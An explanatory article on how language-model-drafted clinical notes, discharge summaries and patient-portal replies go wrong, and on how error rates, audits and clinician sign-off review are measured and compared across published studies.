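# Checking medical text written by language models: sampling, reviewer workload and audit

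## What medical text do language models write, and who checks it?

Hospitals and clinics use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to generate more, to draft paperwork that doctors and nurses used to type themselves. A clinician reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and approves it before it goes into the patient's record or to the patient. The best-known product of this kind is the AI scribe, which records or transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it.

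Hospitals and doctors have quickly begun using language models to write medical text. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey responses from 2,203 US hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. After weighting the responses to represent the country, they estimated that 73% of hospitals used AI to document visits from the conversation, 42% used it for patient-portal messages and 34% used it to write discharge summaries for patients. These figures include hospitals that reported any use at all, so they don't show what share of notes a model drafts. Individual doctors report much lower use. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients. In the UK, *Ambient AI in primary care*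 reported that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used AI scribes in August 2025.

Cleveland Clinic began its full outpatient rollout of an AI scribe in March 2025. A little over a year later, more than 4,800 of its clinicians had used the scribe in more than 3.5 million encounters, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026). Vendor employees co-wrote the paper.

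### Three kinds of text

A visit note is the record of one consultation. KFF Health News described a 30-minute primary care visit in Media, Pennsylvania, at which a scribe wrote the note. At the end, the doctor showed the patient the note, which had sections for medical history, examination findings, and an assessment and plan for her rheumatoid arthritis and hot flashes.

A discharge summary is the account of a hospital stay sent to the patient's next doctor, and its narrative section is called the hospital course. The model writes from the chart, not from a recorded conversation. Say a patient came in with pneumonia on Monday, changed antibiotics on Wednesday and went home on Friday with a chest X-ray due in six weeks. The summary has to cover this in a few lines, drawing on many notes by different people. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*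 (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool at a Dutch academic hospital, made by the record-system vendor Epic and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool received the problem list, coded events and certain types of clinical note in date order. It did not receive laboratory results, vital signs or imaging findings as data, so a blood result reached the model only if somebody had written it into a note.

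Language models draft replies to questions that patients send through a hospital's online portal, such as whether a new blood pressure tablet could explain a cough. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the draft appears with the message, and the clinician either works from it or writes a reply from scratch. The model may have very little information about the patient. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot at Ohio State University in 2023 and 2024, with a model that is now old. For general questions, the model had the patient's age, allergies and future appointments. It had the medication list only for messages that the software classed as clerical. If the software had classed the cough question as general,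 the model would have drafted an answer without that list.

The standard for correctness differs between these texts. A checker can compare a visit note with the conversation and a hospital-course summary with the chart. A reply has to fit the message and the record, but it also has to be sound medical advice, which a checker cannot judge from the source documents alone.

### From conversation to signed record

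*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps in producing a scribe note. A microphone captures the conversation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript with the speakers marked, a language model drafts a note from the transcript, the clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the record.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. In one consultation, for example, the clinician proposes a thumb spica (a splint that keeps the thumb still), immediately withdraws the suggestion and chooses a wrist brace instead.

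The audio of such a visit contains both sentences but nothing that the patient conveyed by pointing. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, reported that they now say such things aloud ("It looks like there's a rash on your right arm") so that the scribe can capture them. Anything left unspoken is lost at this step, and only someone who was in the room could notice that it is missing.

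Speech recognition software can get words wrong. In one test of dictated orthodontic records, cited by O'Kane and colleagues, an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes. The software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker, or omit an "mm-hm" that was the patient's whole answer. A reviewer needs the recording to be sure of catching these errors, because a wrong transcript can look as plausible as a correct one.

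In the wrist case the transcript was correct, but two of the three products still recorded the spica as applied. One of the two had received only the text transcript, so a speech recognition error cannot explain its mistake. The error arose when the language model wrote the draft, which is when it selects what to keep, where to put it and how firmly to state it. A proper check of this step means comparing the draft with the transcript.

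Nobody signed the notes in that study. In a clinic, the doctor would read the draft before signing it, and a doctor who remembers handing over a wrist brace may well notice that the draft says spica. If the doctor misses the error, it goes into the record. Ekstrom (2026) points out in *Beyond Time Saved* that notes guide handoffs, billing codes and the decisions of clinicians who were not at the visit. The error may also spread to later drafts, because tools such as Epic's hospital-course tool write from clinical notes. A checker who compares a summary containing the error with the chart will then find that they agree.

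Some checks are also possible only for a limited time. Products differ in how long they keep audio and transcripts, and O'Kane and colleagues favour automatic deletion where appropriate. Once both are deleted, a reviewer can still judge whether a note is plausible but can no longer check it against what people said.

### Types of error and their severity

Unsupported content, often called hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. In one telephone consultation that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician said that they would examine the patient at this point but couldn't do so by phone. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash.

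An omission is information in the source that the text should contain but does not. In another consultation, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but the note included only a new prescription and no allergy status.

An altered fact is one that appears in the source but is changed in the draft. One clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note said "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* gives a starker example, in which GPT-4's summary changed a negative examination finding to a positive one. Changes in certainty also count as altered facts. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that a diagnosis they had called possible could appear in the draft as settled.

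Wrong attribution assigns a true fact to the wrong person or source. Guo and colleagues heard of a case in which a spouse's transplant status was recorded in the patient's history. A note from Fox and colleagues listed a maternal grandmother's cancer as the mother's, which changes how a later reader would judge the patient's inherited risk.

The boundaries between these types are conventions, so two teams can read the same note correctly and still report a different mix of errors. Fox and colleagues group altered facts and wrong attributions under "wrong output", and they found no published category that fitted the retracted splint. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has seven categories, including needlessly complex language and contradictions between sections of the same document.

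Severity is a separate judgement about an error's consequences. Fox and colleagues use three grades. A critical error would plausibly change clinical action or safety, a supporting error degrades the record without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error has no plausible consequence. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, uses two grades. Major errors affect diagnosis or management, and minor errors have no direct impact. Broadly, a serious error is one that could change care or harm a patient if nobody corrects it, but each study sets its own threshold.

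An error's type is a poor guide to its severity. An invented date for the start of a cough may do no harm. One AI scribe invented an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

### Sign-off review and audit

A common reassurance about all this is that a clinician reviews every draft. It runs together two different jobs.

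In sign-off review, a clinician reads and edits a draft before approving it. The aim is to get that patient's document right, and the signed document doesn't show how many errors the draft contained. An audit is a separate check of a set of documents, usually against their sources, to measure or find errors. Auditors follow a review standard, the written instructions on what counts as an error. An audit can reveal that a product tends to leave out allergies, or that an update has made it worse. It doesn't help patients whose notes weren't sampled, and it may find errors too late to help the others.

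Clinicians' edits are a poor audit of the drafts that language models write. The 30 clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed changed drafts to correct facts, but also to satisfy billing rules, protect themselves legally, follow the habits of their specialty and cut wordy text. A draft may be heavily edited without containing any errors, or left unchanged despite containing several.

In routine use, the Dutch hospital in the study by Mehri and colleagues requires clinicians to review and edit the summaries. For the evaluation, the team disabled editing so that reviewers graded exactly what the model had produced. A hospital that wants to know what ends up in the record has to audit the signed versions, and one that wants to know what sign-off contributes has to audit the drafts as well.

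The signing clinician has an advantage over any outside reviewer because they were at the visit. But an independent expert would come to the note fresh, with the source open, a standard to apply and time set aside. The signing clinician typically has a memory of the visit, a finished, fluent text that may colour that memory, and another patient waiting. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because, as O'Kane and colleagues observe, the reader has to recognise what is absent. The clinician's advantage is also smaller outside the consulting room, where a doctor who signs a hospital-course summary may have met the patient only near the end of the stay.

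Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, links it to time pressure and high workload. The agency also warns of vigilance decrement, in which people who rarely meet an error gradually stop looking for one. Readers may therefore check a scribe's notes less carefully as the scribe improves. Much of the evidence on automation bias in medicine comes from decision support, where a computer makes a specific recommendation, such as which drug to prescribe. Ekstrom considers it an open empirical question how far this evidence applies to written accounts of visits.

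Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that vigilance is an unreliable safeguard, and suggest designing systems to support it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) go further in *Clinician in the loop*, arguing that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who are already working at the limits of their time and attention. Their argument covers medical AI in general and opens with a thyroid scan on which the doctor and the software disagree. That doctor can compare the software's opinion with their own, but a drafted visit note is often the first written account of the visit, so the clinician has no other written account to check it against.

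Having a second expert check every document would avoid much of this, but it is usually impractical. Even at an optimistic five minutes per note, checking Cleveland Clinic's 3.5 million encounters would take nearly 300,000 hours of clinical labour, using up much of the time that scribes are supposed to save. In practice, hospitals that want more than sign-off have to check a sample, screen everything with software, or do both.

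### Measuring a checker

Any checker, human or software, can flag a sound document or pass a faulty one. Suppose, using numbers invented for easy arithmetic, that 100 of 1,000 notes contain a serious error and a checker sorts the notes as follows.

| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

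Sensitivity is the share of documents with errors that the checker flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free documents that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Many papers instead give specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged documents that contain an error, here 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

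Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same checker reads 1,000 notes of which only 20 contain a serious error, it catches 16 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Its positive predictive value drops to 14%, even though its sensitivity and false-alarm rate have not changed. A checker that did well on a test set full of planted errors can therefore raise mostly false alarms on ordinary notes.

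The number of missed errors, 20 in the table, is the hardest to obtain in practice. A hospital that reads only the flagged notes can calculate the positive predictive value but can't tell how many errors the checker missed. To estimate sensitivity, reviewers also have to read some of the 830 notes that the checker passed.

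## How often is the text wrong, and why do audits disagree?

In August 2026 Fox and colleagues reported that 31% of the AI scribe notes they checked contained at least one error. When they applied a looser definition of error to a sample of the same notes, the figure was 97%. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published rates of unsupported content. Some of this variation reflects real differences between products, but much of it comes from how people count errors.

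### A count of errors in three scribes

Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes on 142 consultations from the three commercial scribes, which they call Scribes A, B and C. None of the consultations involved a real patient. They comprised 57 recordings of UK clinicians with actors, 45 simulated US clinic visits and 40 scenarios that the team wrote. Thirty of the written scenarios were seeded with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C processed replayed audio, while Scribe A processed the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, each with a different template. Fox and colleagues work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI but does not sell a scribe.

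To search broadly for errors, the team had Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, go through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an invented fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The passes produced 13,678 candidate errors. The model rated 7,780 of these as low importance, and the team dropped them without checking the ratings.

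To verify the remaining 5,898 candidates, two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the note and the transcript for each one. Both were told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. They agreed on rejecting 4,663 and accepting 423. A third model settled the other 812 and accepted 195. That left 618 verified errors, about one in ten of the candidates reviewed.

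Several passes could find the same mistake, so the team estimates that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. This double counting doesn't affect the share of notes with an error, which was 177 of 565, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. In one note, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. The next largest group was invented names and sexes. When one patient's name was inaudible on the recording, the note called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy. Other notes listed an ECG as done when the clinic had not yet booked it, or turned a choice between two antibiotics into two prescriptions.

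These products had no access to the patient's record, which would usually have given them the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8% (20.8% to 29.0%). The share for a scribe connected to the record could differ, because the record might prevent other errors too or fail to prevent some of these.

The 31.3% figure also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author did not know about the planted traps. Figures for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the products received the consultations in different ways, so the results can't be used to rank them.

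Two clinicians checked samples of the models' work. A physician on the author team read 21 verified errors mixed with nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, without knowing which were which, and upheld 20 of the 21. A clinician from outside the study did the same with 12 different verified errors and four rejected candidates, and upheld all 12. This is reasonable evidence that most of the 618 verified errors are real. But the samples are small, and the clinicians accepted 45 of the 46 items, including all 13 that the models had rejected, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

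The same clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates they reviewed to be genuine errors. The models had rejected 1,697 candidates that they rated important. If at least half of those are errors by a clinician's standard, the strict count leaves out more errors than it includes.

### How the review instruction changes the count

To measure the effect of strictness, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes. They kept the model, evidence and settings the same and changed only the instruction.

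The strict instruction was to reject paraphrases, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences, anything clinically unimportant, and any candidate the model was uncertain about. The lenient instruction was to accept whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model accepted 9.3% of candidates under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one.

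| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error | Errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Both, with a third model to settle splits, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 8.90 |

All four rows describe the same notes. Adding a second model and a tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 made almost no difference, while using GPT-5.5 alone under the same strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error. Changing the instruction had by far the largest effect. The lenient review also accepted every candidate that the strict panel had accepted, so it applied a lower threshold rather than finding a different set of problems.

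The lenient instruction removed the presumption against doubtful candidates, lowered the bar for importance and brought matters of documentation practice into scope. The last change probably explains why the lenient reviewer accepted 88.5% of candidates involving text under the wrong heading, while the strict panel accepted 4.3%. The experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes.

The strict standard of proof excluded some serious errors. The clinicians judged 13 of the rejected candidates to be genuine errors and graded 11 of those as critical, the most serious of the study's three grades. The difference between the strict figure of 28% and the lenient figure of 97% is therefore not just trivial errors, and neither figure is the true error rate.

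Fox and colleagues report that two vendor research teams have seen similar effects in their own products. One team's flagged rate on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it counted reasonable clinical inference as supported. The other team found errors in 24.4% of notes with an automated reviewer and in 6.2% with clinicians working unaided.

### Why audits disagree about omissions

Audits also disagree about which errors are most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified findings in the audit by Fox and colleagues, but 54% to 86% of errors in the three earlier audits they compare it with. Part of the gap may reflect real differences between products, since in one of the earlier audits the same reviewers found that omissions made up 83% of errors for one product and 54% for another.

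The strict standard explains much of the rest. The models accepted 24.6% of the candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. A reviewer can check the transcript to see whether a fact was invented, but has to judge whether a note should have mentioned something. A model told to reject doubtful cases will therefore reject many candidate omissions. If omissions had been accepted at the same rate as fabrications, they would have been the largest class.

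The models also counted a fact as present if it appeared anywhere in the note, even outside the section where a doctor would look for it. Another model pass over 40 rejected omissions attributed ten rejections to this rule. The same team found in a companion study that language models are poor at detecting missing information, so some omissions may never have become candidates.

Much of the disagreement disappears when audits are compared by the share of notes with an error. Measured this way, 15.4% of the notes had a verified omission, close to the 18% in a pilot audit in which physicians assessed 356 of their own notes.

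### From sentences to notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports rates that sound much lower. The authors work for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor. They had GPT-4, now an old model, write notes from 25 mock primary care consultations. They ran each consultation through 18 configurations of prompts and processing steps, which gave 450 notes. The consultations came from the same collection as the UK recordings that Fox and colleagues used.

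Two doctors from a group of 50 compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found unsupported content in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

When 1.47% of sentences are unsupported, the share of notes containing an unsupported sentence can be much higher, because each note has many sentences. The average here was 12,999 ÷ 450, or about 29. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that all 29 are supported is then 0.9853<sup>29</sup>, or about 65%, so about 35% of notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. Under the same assumption, if a share *p* of sentences is wrong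 and a note has *n* sentences, the share of notes with at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table applies this to each error count. For omissions, *n* is the number of sentences in the transcript, about 110 on average.

| Error | Sentences affected | Rate per sentence | Average per note | Notes with at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported content, any | 191 | 1.47% | 0.42 | 35% |
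| Unsupported content, major | 84 | 0.65% | 0.19 | 17% |
| Omission, any | 1,712 | 3.45% | 3.8 | 98% |
| Omission, major | 286 | 0.58% | 0.64 | 47% |

The last column is calculated as if errors fell on sentences independently and all notes ran the same risk, but errors cluster. One configuration, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 unsupported sentences in 25 notes. Treating that configuration separately lowers the estimated share of notes with an unsupported sentence from 35% to about 31%, and accounting for clustering within the others would lower it further. The 31% matches the headline figure from Fox and colleagues only by coincidence, since they counted other kinds of error too. Without the count for each note, only wide limits are certain. If every unsupported sentence fell in a different note, 42% of notes would have one, and if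 the errors filled entire notes, fewer than 2% would.

The 450 notes also include some from configurations that the team tried and abandoned, so the averages don't describe any one product. One configuration left out 61 major items across 25 notes, and a later version of it left out none. Differences this large between prompts for the same model show that measurement methods don't explain all the variation in published rates.

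Changing the unit also changes how the two kinds of error compare. Omissions are a little over twice as common as unsupported content per sentence, but nine times as common per note. This is because omissions are counted per transcript sentence and unsupported content per note sentence, and a transcript has nearly four times as many sentences as a note. Asgari and colleagues stress that unsupported content is more likely to be major (44% against 17% for omissions), but omissions are so numerous that they still account for more than three times as many major errors.

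The team also concludes that its best configurations made fewer errors than human note-takers. I would put little weight on that claim.

The figure for human-written notes, one error and four omissions per note, comes from an earlier study in which different reviewers counted errors of any severity. The headline results for the best configurations include only major errors.

### Comparison with text written by clinicians

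A comparison is fairer when the same reviewers judge both kinds of text. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) did this for 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians reviewed a summary by a physician and one by a language model for each stay, without knowing which was which. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is also now old.

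The model's summaries contained 2.91 errors on average, and the physicians' contained 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions. Reviewers scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 1.35 for the model's errors and 1.34 for the physicians'. Six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. For whole summaries, average potential harm was low for both but higher for the model (0.84 against 0.36), perhaps because its errors added up.

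The model did worse than the physicians, whose own summaries were far from error-free. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the model, because its summaries were unedited drafts, while the physicians' were finished documents from the record. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes to compare, so we can't tell from their 31.3% whether scribes make records better or worse.

### Rating scales

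Many evaluations rate the note as a whole and don't count errors. A common tool is the PDQI-9, a questionnaire for scoring a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Raters using it can disagree badly. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 test on 220 emergency department notes, half of them written with human scribes, in which the correlation between two raters' scores was 0.07 (0 means the scores were unrelated, and 1 that they rose and fell together perfectly). One note received 18 points out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other. The raters had no training in the scale, which may explain some of the disagreement.

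Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the scribe vendor Suki, report much better agreement between raters in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*. Pairs of clinicians used a modified PDQI-9 to score AI and physician notes for 97 visits. An index of agreement was above 0.7 on most items, which the team counts as high. The exceptions were mainly in cardiology, where one rater consistently gave lower scores than the other.

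That index can be high even when raters agree only by chance. In its standard form, it compares the variance between raters with the variance that random scoring would produce, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If one rater gives a note 4 and the other gives it 5, the variance is 0.5 and the index is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Two raters who tossed a coin between 4 and 5 for every note would therefore appear to agree well, although their scores would not show which notes were better. Average scores in this study were mostly around 4, so this problem could affect its results. Correlation, by contrast, can be low even when raters give similar scores, if all the notes are about equally good.

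Two Suki employees, Swanson and Gupta, have since argued against the scale in *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*. In their test on 84 paired notes, raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination, and even accuracy scores were unreliable. They add that a note with a wrong dose can still score well if the rest of it is well organised and consistent. Training raters might improve their agreement, but notes with serious errors could still score well, so a hospital that wants to know how often its notes are wrong needs to count errors.

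### What an error rate must state

An error rate means little unless readers know its unit, source of truth, review standard and severity cut-off, and whether it describes drafts or signed text. The main studies above differ on nearly all of these.

| Study | Unit | Source of truth | Review standard | Severity cut-off | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with at least one error | Transcript | Models told to reject doubtful candidates | Low-importance candidates dropped | Drafts |
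| Asgari and colleagues | Note sentences or transcript sentences | Transcript | Two doctors, with a senior clinician for disagreements | None; major errors also reported separately | Drafts |
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Errors per summary | Notes from the hospital stay | Two physicians, unaware of the author | None; each error scored for harm | Model drafts and physicians' finished summaries |

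Auditors who check a summary only against the patient's notes can mark a correct statement as an error. In the San Francisco study, physicians' summaries had about as much unsupported content as the model's, possibly because the physicians knew things about their patients that were not in the notes.

A review standard should also list what reviewers looked for. Fox and colleagues did not search specifically for stigmatising language or for errors in drug and code terminology, so their count isn't evidence that these are rare. They also describe a hidden severity cut-off. A vendor advertised that its notes captured 90.2% of the relevant information but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

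The AI text in all three studies consisted of drafts, so the rates don't show how many errors remain after sign-off.

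## How many errors does the signing clinician catch?

In the studies below, clinicians caught from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of the errors in drafts, depending heavily on the kind of error. To measure this, researchers have to know what was wrong with a draft before the clinician read it. Some plant errors, while others check the drafts separately and then look for the same errors in the signed text.

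### Planted errors in replies to patients

Biro and colleagues ran a simulation of replying to patient messages, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each handled 18 messages that came with an AI-drafted reply, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors, which were in four of the drafts. One draft had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

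On average, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the four erroneous drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Each error got past at least 13 of them, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. The errors were about equally hard to catch, although they ranged from a typo to a medical emergency.

Seven to nine physicians sent each erroneous draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in.

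With only 20 physicians, these figures are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%. The experiment had no comparison group writing replies from scratch. A doctor who doesn't know the current vaccination guidance will miss outdated advice whoever wrote it, and some of the physicians might have overlooked the ketoacidosis without a draft too. So the results show that errors get through sign-off, but not that the drafts caused the doctors to miss them. Despite the errors, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought them safe to use.

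### Errors in drafts for real patients

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on medRxiv in October, reports a trial that followed drafts into real patients' records. Researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive a discharge document either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI-assisted documents.

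Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported additions, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 62% to 93% for the additions and 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These intervals treat the errors as independent, although some may have come from the same document.

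A wrongly expanded abbreviation is hard to notice because it usually fits the sentence. For example, clinicians write "D/C" for both "discharge" and "discontinue", and either word reads naturally before a list of medicines. An unsupported addition makes a new claim, which a doctor who has just treated the child may recognise as false.

Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records. That is reassuring about the errors that got through, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, and finding none in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Families understood both kinds of document about equally well.

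### Edited drafts compared with raw drafts

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues tested whether an AI draft gets better when a doctor edits it. They ran the study at a hospital in Seoul, using a small model they had trained on the hospital's own notes. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by themselves, took an hour's break, and then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Three other physicians scored all the versions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

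| Average score | Written without AI | AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

Editing made the drafts more concise, but the safest reading is that it did not measurably improve their correctness. The edited drafts scored slightly lower than the raw ones for completeness and correctness. The drop in correctness may not be real, because the raters agreed only weakly about correctness, and each of them saw the same draft six times, next to six different physicians' notes, and may have come to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and raw drafts differed significantly only in conciseness.

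However, an audit of the 50 drafts found only one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication was a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced one left it in. All six had written up the same patient earlier that day, so they were about as well placed to catch an invented procedure as a reviewer could be.

Song and colleagues checked the omissions against the notes that the physicians had written without AI. In 21 of 36 cases, the physician had left out the same item as the model. The team concludes that these details were mostly unimportant. That may be right, but the overlap also means that doctors will often not restore an item the model leaves out, because they wouldn't have included it either.

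Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, found a less favourable trade-off at NYU Langone, a New York health system. Ten resident physicians (doctors in specialist training) edited two summaries for each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own physicians and one by a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the chart and three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text.

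Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, making 200 comparisons. They rated the AI versions as more complete. But they found fewer fabrications in the physicians' version in 52 comparisons and fewer in the AI version in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the raters attributed many of the fabrications to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

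Small and colleagues describe this as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians under time pressure to make more documentation errors than they do now. The design doesn't quite establish that, because the senior physicians compared only edited versions. The AI summaries may have started with more fabrications, and the residents may have caught the same share in both sets.

### A review chain that removed most errors

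Before language models, many doctors dictated their notes. Speech recognition software produced a rough text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes from 2016 through these steps at two US health systems. They carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared every version of the note with their transcript. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care, including through billing or litigation.

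| Version of the note | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 41 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 21 | 7.8% |

The drop from 63.6% to 7.8% shows, as O'Kane and colleagues say, that human review of drafts makes a meaningful difference. The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians then removed about half of what was left. The transcriptionists had the recording and no other task at the time. With an AI scribe there is no transcriptionist, so the physician is the only human reader.

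Physician review is still worthwhile, particularly for significant errors. Physicians removed 49% of these but only 27% of the others, net of any errors they introduced. They removed close to half of the significant errors in discharge summaries, office notes and operative notes alike.

Zhou and colleagues warned in 2018 that leaving all the editing to clinicians might increase errors if they could not review their notes properly. The studies' results can be compared, although they concern very different errors.

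| Study | Reviewers | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians, in a simulation | Four errors in drafted replies | About a third |
| Paediatric trial described by Yesil | Emergency clinicians, with real patients | Unsupported additions | 18 of 22 |
| Same trial | Same clinicians | Wrongly expanded abbreviations | 6 of 22 |
| Song and colleagues | Six emergency physicians, in a simulation | One fabricated procedure | Five of six physicians |
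| Zhou and colleagues | Signing physicians, with real patients | Significant dictation errors left by transcriptionists | 20 of 41 (net) |

These shares give a rough idea of how many signed scribe notes might still contain errors. Fox and colleagues found roughly 265 errors, spread over 31% of their drafts. If the signing clinician had a 50% chance of catching each error, 16% to 20% of all the notes would still contain at least one after sign-off, depending on how the errors were distributed. If the chance were one-third, as in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 21% to 24% of the notes would. The catch rate for scribe notes could be higher than either, because the signing clinician was at the visit.

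### Why clinicians miss errors

The simplest explanation is that some clinicians barely read the text. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous blank marked with question marks for the physician to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes (7.4%) that still had these blanks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Fluent wording cannot explain why physicians missed these blanks, because the blanks interrupted the sentences.

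Clinicians can miss errors that look like ordinary text. In the same study, one signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass". The odd wording there was at least a clue. A language model's errors rarely contain such a clue, because they come in well-formed sentences like those a doctor would write.

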